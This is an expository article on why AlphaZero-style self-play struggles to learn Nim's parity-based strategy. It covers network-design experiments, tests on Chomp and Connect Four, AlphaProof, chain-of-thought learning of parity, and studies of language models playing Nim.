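For [3,4,5], the ideal memory starts at 000. It holds 011 after the heap of three, 111 after the heap of four, and 010, the nim-sum, after the heap of five. The scoring network then only has to check whether the memory contains any 1s. Schulman warned that XOR isn't easy for neural networks to learn, but expected it to be possible with enough data.

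This design also handles boards of any size. Schulman's network outputs one score per position, so it doesn't need the fixed list of moves required by a network that outputs one number per move. The program tries each legal move, scores the resulting board and chooses the best. TD-Gammon, which learned to play backgammon at a professional level in the early 1990s, chose its moves the same way. From [3,4,5], a program would score 12 boards and find that only [1,4,5] brings the memory back to 000.

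Riis added recurrence to the 2026 version of the paper as a third way to overcome the barrier and worked out how to choose the move with fewer updates. After one pass through the heaps, the memory contains the nim-sum but not the heaps. The program therefore reads the heaps a second time and checks whether XORing each one with the nim-sum makes it smaller. On a board of 20 heaps with up to 300 legal moves, the two passes take 40 updates, while scoring the board after every legal move could take 6,000.

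Each update needs at most 18 layers of restricted units. This doesn't contradict the theorem because the number of updates grows with the board, so the whole computation is no longer shallow.

Recurrence helps only if the update can reverse what is in memory. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and Zela, 2024) examines recurrent networks with linear updates, such as Mamba, which developers use as faster alternatives to transformers. In the simplest case, such a network multiplies a stored number by a factor at each step. If the factor is −1 for each 1 in the string and 1 for each 0, the sign of the stored number gives the parity. Mamba's standard design allows only factors between 0 and 1, so the sign cannot change.

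Grazzi and colleagues proved that limited-precision networks of this kind can't compute parity if their factors are all positive. When they allowed negative factors, Mamba and a related network called DeltaNet learned parity in their experiments. They also noted that recurrent networks with nonlinear updates, such as the LSTM, handle parity well.

The LSTM in the Nim study had the right kind of update, but its task was harder than that of Schulman's network. It received each heap as a row of marks, so it had to learn to convert each count into binary digits before it could combine the heaps, and it had to learn this from game results.

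### One frame against two

Riis tested the copying rule by training networks on correct answers. One network saw only the current position and barely beat guessing on 20 heaps. A second network with the same design also received the previous position.

Every example started from a random winning position. A teacher that knew Bouton's rule made a winning move, which brought the nim-sum to zero, and a random legal move followed. The network then had to find a winning reply. Riis generated a million such examples and kept two sets of 100,000 for validation and testing.

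The one-frame network stayed between 7.5 and 8.1 percent accuracy throughout. The two-frame network learned in stages:

| Passes over the training data | Two-frame accuracy on test positions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% |
| 23 | 53.8% |
| 45 | 87.6% |
| 67 | 98.9% |
| 178 | 99.998% |

Accuracy stayed near 54 percent for many passes before it rose again. To see what the network was getting wrong, Riis compared the XOR change of each chosen move with the change needed to win. After 23 passes, the network failed on 46,206 of the 100,000 test positions. In all but two of these, the only error was in the lowest binary digit of the change. For example, if the opponent had changed a heap by 6, the network might change one by 7 instead of 6. After 178 passes, only two errors remained, both of this kind.

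In the earlier version of the paper, Riis suggested that the network had first learned to always give the lowest digit the same value. The required change was odd about 53.6 percent of the time in the data, so always choosing an odd change would produce roughly the observed accuracy. Random moves explain that figure, because a heap of up to 15 counters can shrink from one size to another in 120 ways, and 64 of them, or 53.3 percent, switch the heap between odd and even.

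The network made no illegal moves on the test set, which also fits this explanation. In eight of the 120 ways, the required change is exactly 1, so a network that got the lowest digit wrong would propose a change of 0, which is illegal because it leaves the heap as it was. Guessing that digit at random would have produced more than 3,000 illegal moves. The 2026 version still treats the cause as unknown because nobody has examined what the network computed internally or repeated the run.

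The two-frame network has 20,480 more weights than the other network, about 12 percent, because its input is longer. That difference is too small to explain the gap between their results. Including the earlier position in the input made the task much easier to learn.

The AC⁰ barrier is a less certain explanation for the one-frame network's failure. The interactive page from Queen Mary University of London attributes the failure to the network's dependence on the nim-sum of the whole board, which is plausible. But the theorem doesn't apply to either network, because both used ordinary floating-point numbers and signed weights. Leaving aside a normalisation step, their first hidden layer was also wide enough to hold the nim-sum. The zigzag construction needs 21 units for each parity of 20 bits, or 84 units for four digits, and the layer had 256. The later layers might have been too small to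 turn the nim-sum into a move, or training may have failed to find the right weights, as it often does with parity.

The test also used only positions that meet the copying rule's condition. Every previous position had nim-sum zero, so 99.998 percent is the accuracy of replies to an opponent who has just moved from a balanced board. The test did not measure accuracy in positions that follow an unbalanced one.

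### Four policies that classify positions

For the rollout method, Riis trained a network with four policy heads, one for each binary digit, to imitate the designed policies on 200,000 examples. The test was to tell 1,000 winning positions from 1,000 losing ones, each with 20 heaps. A simple controller played one game with each head in turn, stopping and declaring the position winning as soon as the starting player won a game. If the starting player lost all four, the controller declared the position losing.

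The controller classified all 2,000 positions correctly, using an average of 2.87 games per position. With only the head for the ones digit, it classified 76.8 percent correctly. It identified every losing position but only 53.6 percent of the winning ones, because that head detects only odd nim-sums, and eight of the 15 possible nonzero nim-sums are odd.

The score was perfect even though two of the heads were often wrong. The heads for the ones and twos digits always gave the game result they were trained to give, but the heads for the fours and eights digits did so in only 73.5 and 74.0 percent of positions, respectively. Because the controller recognised every losing position, these two heads must have been right on all 1,000 of them. Their errors, 531 for the fours head and 520 for the eights head, were therefore all in the 1,000 winning positions, where each head was right slightly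 less than half the time.

Those errors did not lower the score because the controller often stopped before reaching these heads. The first head alone was enough for 536 of the winning positions. The later heads may have made most of their errors on those same positions, which would explain both the similar numbers and the perfect score.

Classifying a position takes less information than choosing a move in it. To calculate the winning move directly, a program needs all four digits, and this network would have had them all right in at most 47 percent of the winning positions. The program could instead try each legal move until it finds one that leaves a position classified as losing. A board of this size has about 150 legal moves, most of which leave winning positions, so even a small error rate would matter. A test with no errors on 1,000 winning positions can't rule out an error rate of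 three in 1,000. At that rate, a program that checked every move would mistake at least one losing move for a winning one in roughly a third of its decisions.

### What the designers supplied

Riis reports a single training run for each of the two experiments. The earlier version of the paper said the same pattern held for many board sizes and settings, and that the code and data were public. The 2026 version withdraws both statements. It reports only the two documented runs and says that the public repository lacks what other researchers would need to reproduce them.

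The networks also received far more help than a program learning by self-play. All of them saw heap sizes in binary, which Shipman had called cheating. The four rollout policies nearly supply the rule itself, since designing one policy per binary digit requires knowing that the parities of those digits decide the game. The previous position reveals much less about the rule, and many programs receive it anyway. But the labels in that experiment came from a teacher that played perfectly, which Friedman had thought unfair.

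None of the experiments used self-play, and Riis leaves open whether it could discover any of the three methods. Two-frame inputs pose a particular difficulty at the start of training. Copying the opponent's change wins only if the opponent moved from a balanced position, meaning one with nim-sum zero, and only about 6 percent of positions on the seven-heap board are balanced. If the early games of weak players visited balanced and unbalanced positions roughly in proportion to their numbers, copying would be the wrong reply to about 94 percent of the opponent's moves. The program would have to play well enough to reach balanced positions regularly before copying began to help. It might learn to copy near the end of the game, where search can find balanced positions without the network's help, and then extend the method to larger boards.

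## Tests on Chomp and Connect Four, and how far the result extends

Zhou and Riis write that the difficulties they found in Nim "naturally extend to the broader class of impartial games". They base this on the Sprague–Grundy theorem, by which every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap. But Nim with one heap is trivial, so the theorem alone doesn't support their conclusion. The difficulty in Nim comes from combining many heaps, so another impartial game shares it only if its positions can break up into many independent parts.

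### Sprouts positions that behave like Nim

Zhou and Riis's example of such a game is Sprouts, a pencil-and-paper game by John Conway and Michael Paterson that starts with a few spots. A player draws a curve from one spot to another, or back to the same spot, without crossing any line, and then marks a new spot on the curve. No spot may have more than three line ends, and a player who cannot move loses. The game must end because each move uses two free places for line ends and adds only one.

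Zhou and Riis use a known Sprouts position that has Grundy value 3 and cannot interact with anything drawn around it. Ten copies side by side are equivalent to ten Nim heaps of three counters each. By the definition of the Grundy value, each copy has moves to positions with values 0, 1 and 2, so players can reduce it as they would reduce a heap. Once every copy has value 0 or 1, the player to move wins exactly when the number of copies with value 1 is odd. Because the number of copies has no limit, this parity problem can be arbitrarily large.

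An expert who has to handle every such drawing therefore needs to work out the same kind of parities as a Nim expert. A champion may not need to, because the usual game starts with bare spots and good players may never reach a long row of closed-off copies. Zhou and Riis did not train a program on Sprouts.

### When the equivalent heap is hard to find

Riis acknowledges that the size of the equivalent heap can be hard to find, and that some impartial games contain no large parity problem. So his theorem about Nim applies to another game only if someone shows how to encode a parity in that game's positions.

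In Sprouts, finding a position's Grundy value, the size of the equivalent Nim heap, takes a great deal of computation. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (Čížek, Balko and Schmid, 2025) describes a program that places a Nim heap beside the position and works out who wins the combined game. It starts with an empty heap and adds one counter at a time, running a separate search for each heap, until the combined game is lost for the player to move. The size of that heap is the Grundy value, because two equal heaps cancel.

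The program runs efficiently on 1,024 processor cores and settled 42 new starting positions, nearly doubling the number of known results. The new results agree with a 1991 conjecture that the first player wins exactly when the number of spots leaves a remainder of 3, 4 or 5 when divided by six. A proof of the conjecture would not supply the winning moves.

Some impartial games probably have no fast general method for deciding who wins. In Node Kayles, players take turns picking a point in a network, and each pick also rules out the neighbouring points. Deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete, meaning that a fast method could be used to quickly solve every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If a self-play program failed at Node Kayles, this difficulty could explain the failure without parity.

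Wythoff's game has no large parity problem. It has only two heaps, and a player may take any number of counters from one heap or the same number from both. The smallest losing positions are [0,0], [1,2], [3,5] and [4,7]. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* gives a recipe for building a perfect network, without training, for any finite impartial game. For Nim, the number of gates grows only with the number of possible moves. For Wythoff's game, it needs one gate for every losing position that can occur, so the network can need more gates than one for Nim even though the game has no large parities.

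### Chomp and its contrast with Connect Four

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, July 2026), Kong, Ram and Yu tested AlphaZero-style training on Chomp, another impartial game, and on Connect Four, a partisan game.

Chomp is played on a rectangular grid whose top-left square is poisoned. Players take turns picking a remaining square and removing it along with every square below it, to its right, or both. Whoever takes the poisoned square loses.

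*Structural Results for 4 x n Chomp* (2026) recalls a short proof that the first player can win on every board larger than a single square. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. If the first player opened by taking only the bottom-right square, the second player would have a winning reply. But every opening move removes the bottom-right square, so the first player could have opened with that reply and left the same board. The second player therefore has no winning strategy. The proof doesn't show which opening move wins.

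In Chomp on a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves an L with two equal arms. The arms act as two equal Nim heaps, so the first player then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. No comparably simple rule is known for rectangular boards in general.

The board does not split into independent parts until that diagonal square is gone, and then it splits into only two. A single game of Chomp therefore tests a program on an impartial game without the large parities of Nim.

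In Connect Four, players drop discs of their own colour into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. The first player can force a win by starting in the middle column. The game has about 4.5 trillion positions, but *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) describes a table that gives the correct result for each one. An oracle can therefore grade every move in both games. If AlphaZero had trouble only with impartial games, it should do well at Connect Four.

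### Three versions of the training

Kong and colleagues' plain version follows AlphaZero's usual method and shows the network one board at a time. The multi-frame version, which they tried only on Chomp, shows it the three most recent boards, an idea they took from Riis's two-frame method for Nim. Another version adds a term to the training objective:

loss = policy loss + value loss + λ × oracle loss

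The oracle loss measures how far the network's move probabilities are from a target that favours the oracle's best moves, and λ sets the weight of this loss. If one of 50 legal moves is best, the target gives it about 95 percent of the probability. The search and the value labels are unchanged.

Kong and colleagues trained every version with three random seeds, using 7,000 games per run for Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four. For each version and board, the trained programs then played 60 complete games against themselves, and the researchers compared the moves with the oracle's. They also tested positions reached by random moves. In Chomp, they left out losing positions, which have no best move.

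| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Best moves in full games | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10 | Multi-frame | 0 of 60 | 48.3% | 6 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10 | Oracle loss | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Multi-frame | 0 of 60 | 46.3% | 10 of 35 |
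| Chomp 10×11 | Oracle loss | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | Plain | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | Oracle loss | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |

### Mistakes from the first move

On both rectangular Chomp boards, the plain program chose a losing first move in all 60 games. It played well only when so few squares remained that the search could follow most lines to the end, as in Nim.

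A sample game on the 9×10 board shows how such play produces wrong training labels. The first player started from a winning position but lost by having to take the poisoned square. If we label the game's 23 positions by that result, eight of the first nine labels are wrong and the last 14 are right. In the sample game on the 10×11 board, only two labels are wrong, so the number of wrong labels can vary a lot between games.

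In Chomp, showing the network earlier boards did not help, and on the 9×10 board the multi-frame program did clearly worse than the plain one. Kong and colleagues point out that this does not contradict Riis's result for Nim. Comparing the boards before and after a move reveals a reply in Nim, where a move changes only one heap, but not in Chomp, where a move removes a whole block of squares.

In Connect Four, the plain program made its first mistake at about the second move on average. The oracle loss delayed it to about the sixth, but no game was free of mistakes. The standard is stricter than in Chomp because the solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so a move that keeps a win but takes longer counts as a mistake. Some mistakes did change the result, such as the opening move in the plain program's sample game, which turned a win into a loss.

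In an abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, Kong and colleagues attribute perfect play in Chomp and near-perfect play in Connect Four to the oracle loss. The full results support perfect play in Chomp only for complete games on the 10×11 board, where the program still missed the best move in six of 35 random positions.

### Why the larger board was easier

The oracle loss produced perfect games on the larger Chomp board but not on the smaller one, which seems odd. The winning first moves probably explain the difference.

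We can count Chomp positions by tracing the edge of the remaining squares, a method that *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm* (2024) uses for square boards. The edge runs from one corner of the grid to the opposite corner in steps right or down, so a board with m rows and n columns has (m+n)!/(m! n!) − 1 positions, not counting the empty board. The same method gives the number of positions that can still occur after the winning first move:

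| Board | All positions | Positions left after a winning first move |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 48,619 | 81 |
| 10×10 | 184,755 | 100 |
| 9×10 | 92,377 | 90,375 or 90,666 |
| 10×11 | 352,715 | 2,585 |

On the 10×11 board, the only winning first move removes 72 of the 110 squares. Fewer than 1 percent of the positions can occur after it, so a program that has memorised the move needs to handle only those. On the 9×10 board, the two winning first moves remove only six or nine squares and leave about 98 percent of the positions in play. The program trained on the 10×11 board was closer to a champion than an expert, and its mistakes in random positions are consistent with that.

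The plain program's results on square boards fit the same pattern. In one sample game on each of the 9×9 and 10×10 boards, it made the winning first move and then copied the opponent's moves perfectly. The 10×10 board has twice as many positions as the 9×10 board, on which the plain program failed, but only 100 of them can occur after the winning first move.

### How much better labels help

In Chomp, the same network design played far better when training included the oracle's moves, so a lack of network capacity doesn't explain the plain program's failure. This resembles the control experiment with correct labels that Nim still lacks, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels. A program that learns better moves also plays different games, so adding the oracle's moves changed the training positions as well as the labels.

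The oracle loss has limited value as a practical remedy because it needs a solver that can already find the best moves, and a player with that solver could simply look them up. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau, 2023) addresses a different weakness: AlphaZero starts every training game from the initial position. Kong and colleagues did not compare their method with Trudeau's, called Go-Exploit, and they acknowledge that a comparison would help to separate the effects of poor labels from those of poor coverage.

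Short training may also partly explain the plain programs' weakness, since DeepMind's AlphaZero runs each used more than a thousand times as many games. Other Connect Four programs have done much better. In *Frontier Coding Agents Can Now Implement an AlphaZero Self-Play Machine Learning Pipeline*, Baybar, jsherwood and Kaplan asked AI coding agents in April 2026 to build one within three hours, and some of the programs earned ratings comparable to an external solver's. Kong and colleagues' figures therefore show that AlphaZero's method can fall short of perfect play in a partisan game, but they don't measure the best it can do there.

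Labels can also improve without a solver. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained a value network without tree search. Their program labels a position by evaluating the board after each legal move and taking the best value, much as Q-learning does, so a later blunder doesn't reverse the label.

Boige and colleagues compared this method with a tuned version of AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Hex, a partisan game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. They used perfect solvers only to grade the programs. In both games their method learned more accurate values than AlphaZero did, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move. When they put the new values into AlphaZero's search and left its policy network unchanged, the program made fewer errors.

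The more accurate values did not always produce a stronger player. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, the new program averaged −0.09 against AlphaZero in Connect Four and 0.38 in Hex. It used at most seven network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, compared with AlphaZero's 512.

Boige and colleagues did not test an impartial game, and a single Chomp board contains no large parity. To test whether Zhou and Riis's explanation holds outside Nim, researchers could put several small Chomp boards side by side and let players move on one board per turn. The poisoned squares would be off limits, and the last player to move would win. A board with two rows and three columns has only nine positions, which a network could easily memorise. Seven such boards have about 4.8 million, and evaluating them requires the nim-sum of seven Grundy values. If a network mastered one board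 but played at random on seven, the difficulty would be in combining the boards, as it may be in Nim. Training it on correct labels as well would show whether self-play caused the failure.

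## What the result says about mathematics and language models

Zhou and Riis argue that a chess grandmaster relies on millions of learned patterns, while a person masters Nim through a single mathematical insight. They conclude that AlphaZero learns well by association but "fails when a problem requires a form of symbolic reasoning" that it can't pick up from the correlation between positions and results. They present this conclusion as a challenge to the ambition of Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, to "solve intelligence" and apply it to everything else.

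In its press release, Queen Mary University of London made the more modest claim that the results help map where today's methods can struggle and where more abstract representations or hybrid systems may help. Riis added that impressive performance alone does not prove that a system has learned the underlying principle. The Nim experiments support his point, since a program's rating can rise while its network learns little about most positions, but the wider claim needs evidence from outside Nim. Mathematics is the obvious place to look, and DeepMind had applied AlphaZero's method to it almost two years before the journal published the Nim study.

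### AlphaZero's method applied to proofs

DeepMind's program AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, the proof assistant that Riis used for his theorems about Nim. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it couples a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove a mathematical statement by searching over possible proof steps, much as AlphaZero searches over moves. The language model trains on each proof that Lean verifies, so it guides the search better on harder statements.

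People have written too few proofs in Lean to train a system like AlphaProof. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting collection at 80 million formal problems, or roughly 80 for each original. According to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), AlphaProof also trains while it attempts the hardest problems, generating millions of variants of each and learning from them until it can solve the original.

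At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each, AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory. One of them was the hardest of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and no program solved the two in combinatorics. The combined score of 28 was one point short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

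Language models have since gone much further. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*), and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. An attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

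None of these accounts describes AlphaZero-style self-play, so the Riemann proof is evidence about AI in mathematics but not about the method that failed at Nim. AlphaProof does learn in AlphaZero's way, and it shows that this kind of learning can produce exact symbolic reasoning. That contradicts the broad conclusion as Zhou and Riis word it, although AlphaProof differs from the Nim program in more than its subject.

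### What AlphaProof had and the Nim program lacked

The Nim program could only choose moves, and its network had no output for expressing a rule. In Lean, Bouton's theorem can be stated in a few lines and proved for boards of every size. Anything the program learned about boards in general had to be in its network's weights, and training would have had to find it through many small adjustments.

AlphaProof also gets better labels from Lean than a Nim player gets from a game. A blunder in a self-play game can make labels false, but any proof that Lean accepts is valid, however clumsy. A failed search is less informative, since a proof may exist that the program didn't find. Good labels alone would probably not have been enough for the Nim player, because Riis's one-frame network trained on perfect labels and still barely beat guessing on 20 heaps.

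The check covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the problem people had in mind. This does little harm during training, because a valid proof of a mistranslated problem is still a valid proof, but it matters a great deal for a famous conjecture. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts would still have to check what the Lean file proved. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its library, endorsed the file as a proof of the classical conjecture.

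Finally, AlphaProof's language model had already trained on existing text before its first search. It then practised on problems of widely varying difficulty, so it could solve easy ones early. The Nim network started with random weights and trained only on its own games, all from the same full board. Since AlphaProof had all these advantages together, we can't tell from its success which of them a Nim program would need.

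### Parity in written steps

A language model can also write down an intermediate result and read it back. For parity this changes the task completely. To find the nim-sum of the seven-heap starting board, a model can keep a running total:

| Next heap | In binary | Running nim-sum | In binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | 1 | 0001 |
| 3 | 0011 | 2 | 0010 |
| 5 | 0101 | 7 | 0111 |
| 7 | 0111 | 0 | 0000 |
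| 9 | 1001 | 9 | 1001 |
| 11 | 1011 | 2 | 0010 |
| 13 | 1101 | 15 | 1111 |

Each new line depends only on the line above it and one heap, and each digit is the XOR of two bits. The model can then use the final total of 15 to find a winning move such as e3.

The steps have to be reliable. If each of the table's 28 one-digit updates had an independent 1 percent chance of error, the final nim-sum would be right only about 76 percent of the time.

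Schulman's recurrent network would have kept the same running total in its memory. Writing the total out lets training give every line its own correct answer. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps a transformer with one layer. Their model has to learn the parity of a secret set of k bits in a string of d bits, where k is a power of two. It combines the k bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one value is left. For k = 32 this takes 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 steps.

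Kim and Suzuki first proved that learning is hard when training supplies only the final parity. If k grows in proportion to d and there are exponentially many examples, no method that follows slightly inaccurate gradients can do usefully better than guessing within a polynomial number of steps. The proof lets an adversary choose the inaccuracies, so it describes a worst case. They then added a target for every intermediate parity and gave the model the correct earlier values at each step during training. With slightly more than d² examples, up to a constant, and a large enough d, the model can then learn the parity in a single weight update.

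Intermediate steps make a large parity easier to learn because each step depends on only two bits. A string of 64 bits contains 2,016 pairs, compared with about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 of the bits. The parity of the right pair matches the step's target in every example, while the parity of a wrong pair matches about half the time. In the proof, the gradient signal for the right pair shrinks only like 1/d² as the number of bits d grows, whereas the signal for a large parity without steps shrinks exponentially.

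The theorem does not cover learning the parity of two bits. Kim and Suzuki built that parity into the model as a fixed function, so training only had to find which values to combine.

They also ran experiments on 100,000 strings of 64 bits. With k = 32, a model trained only on the final answer learned nothing. A model trained on the steps as well, but working from its own earlier outputs, got better at the steps but did no better than guessing at the answer, because its errors accumulated. A model given the correct earlier values solved the task. So did one that worked from its own outputs but held back each level of the tournament until the level below it was working. In theory, this method needs only log₂ k updates, or five for k = 32.

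*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a similar contrast for the parity of all the bits in a string, with a favourable learning bound when the model trains on intermediate steps and a much weaker one when it doesn't. More generally, a model trained on sufficiently detailed steps can efficiently learn any yes-or-no function that a computer can evaluate efficiently, as *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) notes.

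The LSTM in the Nim study already worked in steps, since it read the board one mark at a time, but it had no targets for those steps. Kim and Suzuki's work extends a 2023 result by Wies and colleagues, who showed that recurrent networks can learn parity efficiently when they have such targets. So the same LSTM might have learned Nim if someone had supplied the running nim-sums after each heap as targets, but that person would have had to know the rule.

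Whether a program can find useful steps from results alone is a harder question. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies it using a simple transformer that has to follow a path through a network of points. The paper proves that a model rewarded only for correct final answers still learns to write out the path one point at a time, provided that enough of the training examples need only a few steps. Without those examples, learning becomes infeasible. Nim has easy examples of this kind near the end of every game. But the rewards in the paper were always correct, whereas weak Nim players often lose from winning positions, so the result of a game can be misleading.

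### Language models that play Nim

Language models are trained on text about Nim, so good play could mean that they remember the strategy, that they calculate their moves, or that they could discover the strategy themselves. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested nine models on the board [1,3,5,7], in the version where taking the last counter loses. Each model played 100 games against a perfect opponent and moved first in half of them. The paper measured how often each model chose a best move, excluding positions where all moves were equally good.

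The three strongest models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, made no mistakes in Nim. The weakest, GPT-5 nano, chose a best move 95.5 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent in tic-tac-toe. In Connect Four, the three strongest models each lost all ten of their games against a plain tree search with 5,000 simulations per move. Newer models may do better at Connect Four, but Nim, which has an arithmetic rule, was the easy game for these models.

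Tree search without a network fared worse at Nim. Rada and Lisý used a version that evaluates positions by playing random games, with 1,000 simulations per move. On a board with only 384 positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it in all 100 games, including 50 that the search could have won by force.

Rada and Lisý disguised the game to see how much the models relied on memory. In one version the players dim light bulbs, in another they add counters until each heap reaches a target, and in a third they move four characters away from a danger. The strongest models still chose a best move at least 99 percent of the time. The lowest score was 91.7 percent, by the open model GPT-OSS in the version with added counters.

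The disguises did not hide the game very well, since most summaries of the models' reasoning mentioned Nim by name. GPT-5.4 named it in 76 percent of summaries when counters were added, and made no mistakes in that version. Rada and Lisý take this as a sign of reasoning over recall, but they acknowledge that a model can recognise a game without naming it. The board is also small enough to solve without any rule. In ordinary Nim, the models wrote about 700 to 12,000 tokens (pieces of words) per move, enough to calculate a nim-sum or follow many lines of play.

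An earlier test points more towards memory. Oh, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents*, gave models positions from several impartial games, each with exactly one best move. In Fibonacci Nim, a player may take at most twice as many counters as the opponent just took. In Kayles, a player knocks down pins in a row and may split it in two. The table shows how often each model found the best move with a standard prompt:

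| Model | Nim | Fibonacci Nim | Chomp | Kayles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 33% | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82% | 42% | 19% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 35% | 5% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99% | 42% | 8% | 47% |

Every model did far better at Nim than at the other games. Chomp has no simple general rule, so low scores there are unsurprising. Fibonacci Nim does have one. The player writes the number of counters as a sum of non-consecutive Fibonacci numbers and takes the smallest. That rule is much less famous than Bouton's rule for Nim, and the models were less than half as accurate as they were at Nim. Most of these models date from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher.

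Oh and colleagues also had the models describe the situation and write a general strategy before choosing a move. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at Nim then rose from 75 to 100 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy at Kayles rose from 1 to 42 percent. The models wrote these strategies themselves, so they must have either remembered them or worked them out, but the scores don't show which.

Neither study tests discovery, and no published test appears to separate it cleanly from recall. Friedman's challenge, to find the strategy for Nim without being told it, makes little sense for a model that has read the answer. An invented game would not fully solve the problem, because a model that knows the Sprague–Grundy theorem could apply it to the new game. A better test would be to train a model on text with no mention of Nim or the theory of impartial games, let it play on small boards, and then ask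 it for a rule that works with 50 heaps. In the Riemann proof, a language model helped discover mathematics that nobody could have remembered, but a mathematician was guiding it and it wasn't learning from games.

### Symbolic modules and scratch paper

At the end of their paper, Zhou and Riis say they expect stronger programs to combine a neural network with a separate module for logical operations such as parity and XOR. AlphaProof already combined a network with a symbolic system, though Zhou and Riis do not discuss it.

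How much of the solution such a module provides depends on what it contains. Lean contains no strategy for Nim or any other game, so a program that used it would still have to find one. A module that computes XOR provides the key operation, much as binary heap sizes do. The three-heap network in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* is the extreme case, since the whole rule was built into its 4,323 parameters rather than learned.

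Zhou and Riis also propose letting a program take "meta-actions", which are not moves in the game. It might write on scratch paper, look something up in an external memory, carry out a logical operation or call a solver for part of the problem. Language models that reason in writing already do something similar. Zhou and Riis think the main challenge is teaching a program when and how to use such actions.

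A small example shows why that could be difficult. Suppose a Nim program has a scratch register that starts at zero, and before each move it may choose a heap and XOR its size into the register. With seven heaps, it has to choose each heap exactly once to get the nim-sum. If it makes seven choices at random, it succeeds about once in 163 attempts. With 20 heaps and 20 choices, it succeeds about once in 43 million. A program that leaves out one heap gets little or no reward for including the others, because the parity of part of the board gives little information about the parity of the whole.

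Random choices succeed half the time with two heaps and 22 percent of the time with three. A program trained on many small boards could therefore find the right calculation by chance and then extend it to larger ones, which fits Ran-Milo and colleagues' finding about simple examples. Adding a register that supplies XOR to Zhou and Riis's program would test this directly. The program would still have to learn the rule for using XOR from its games.
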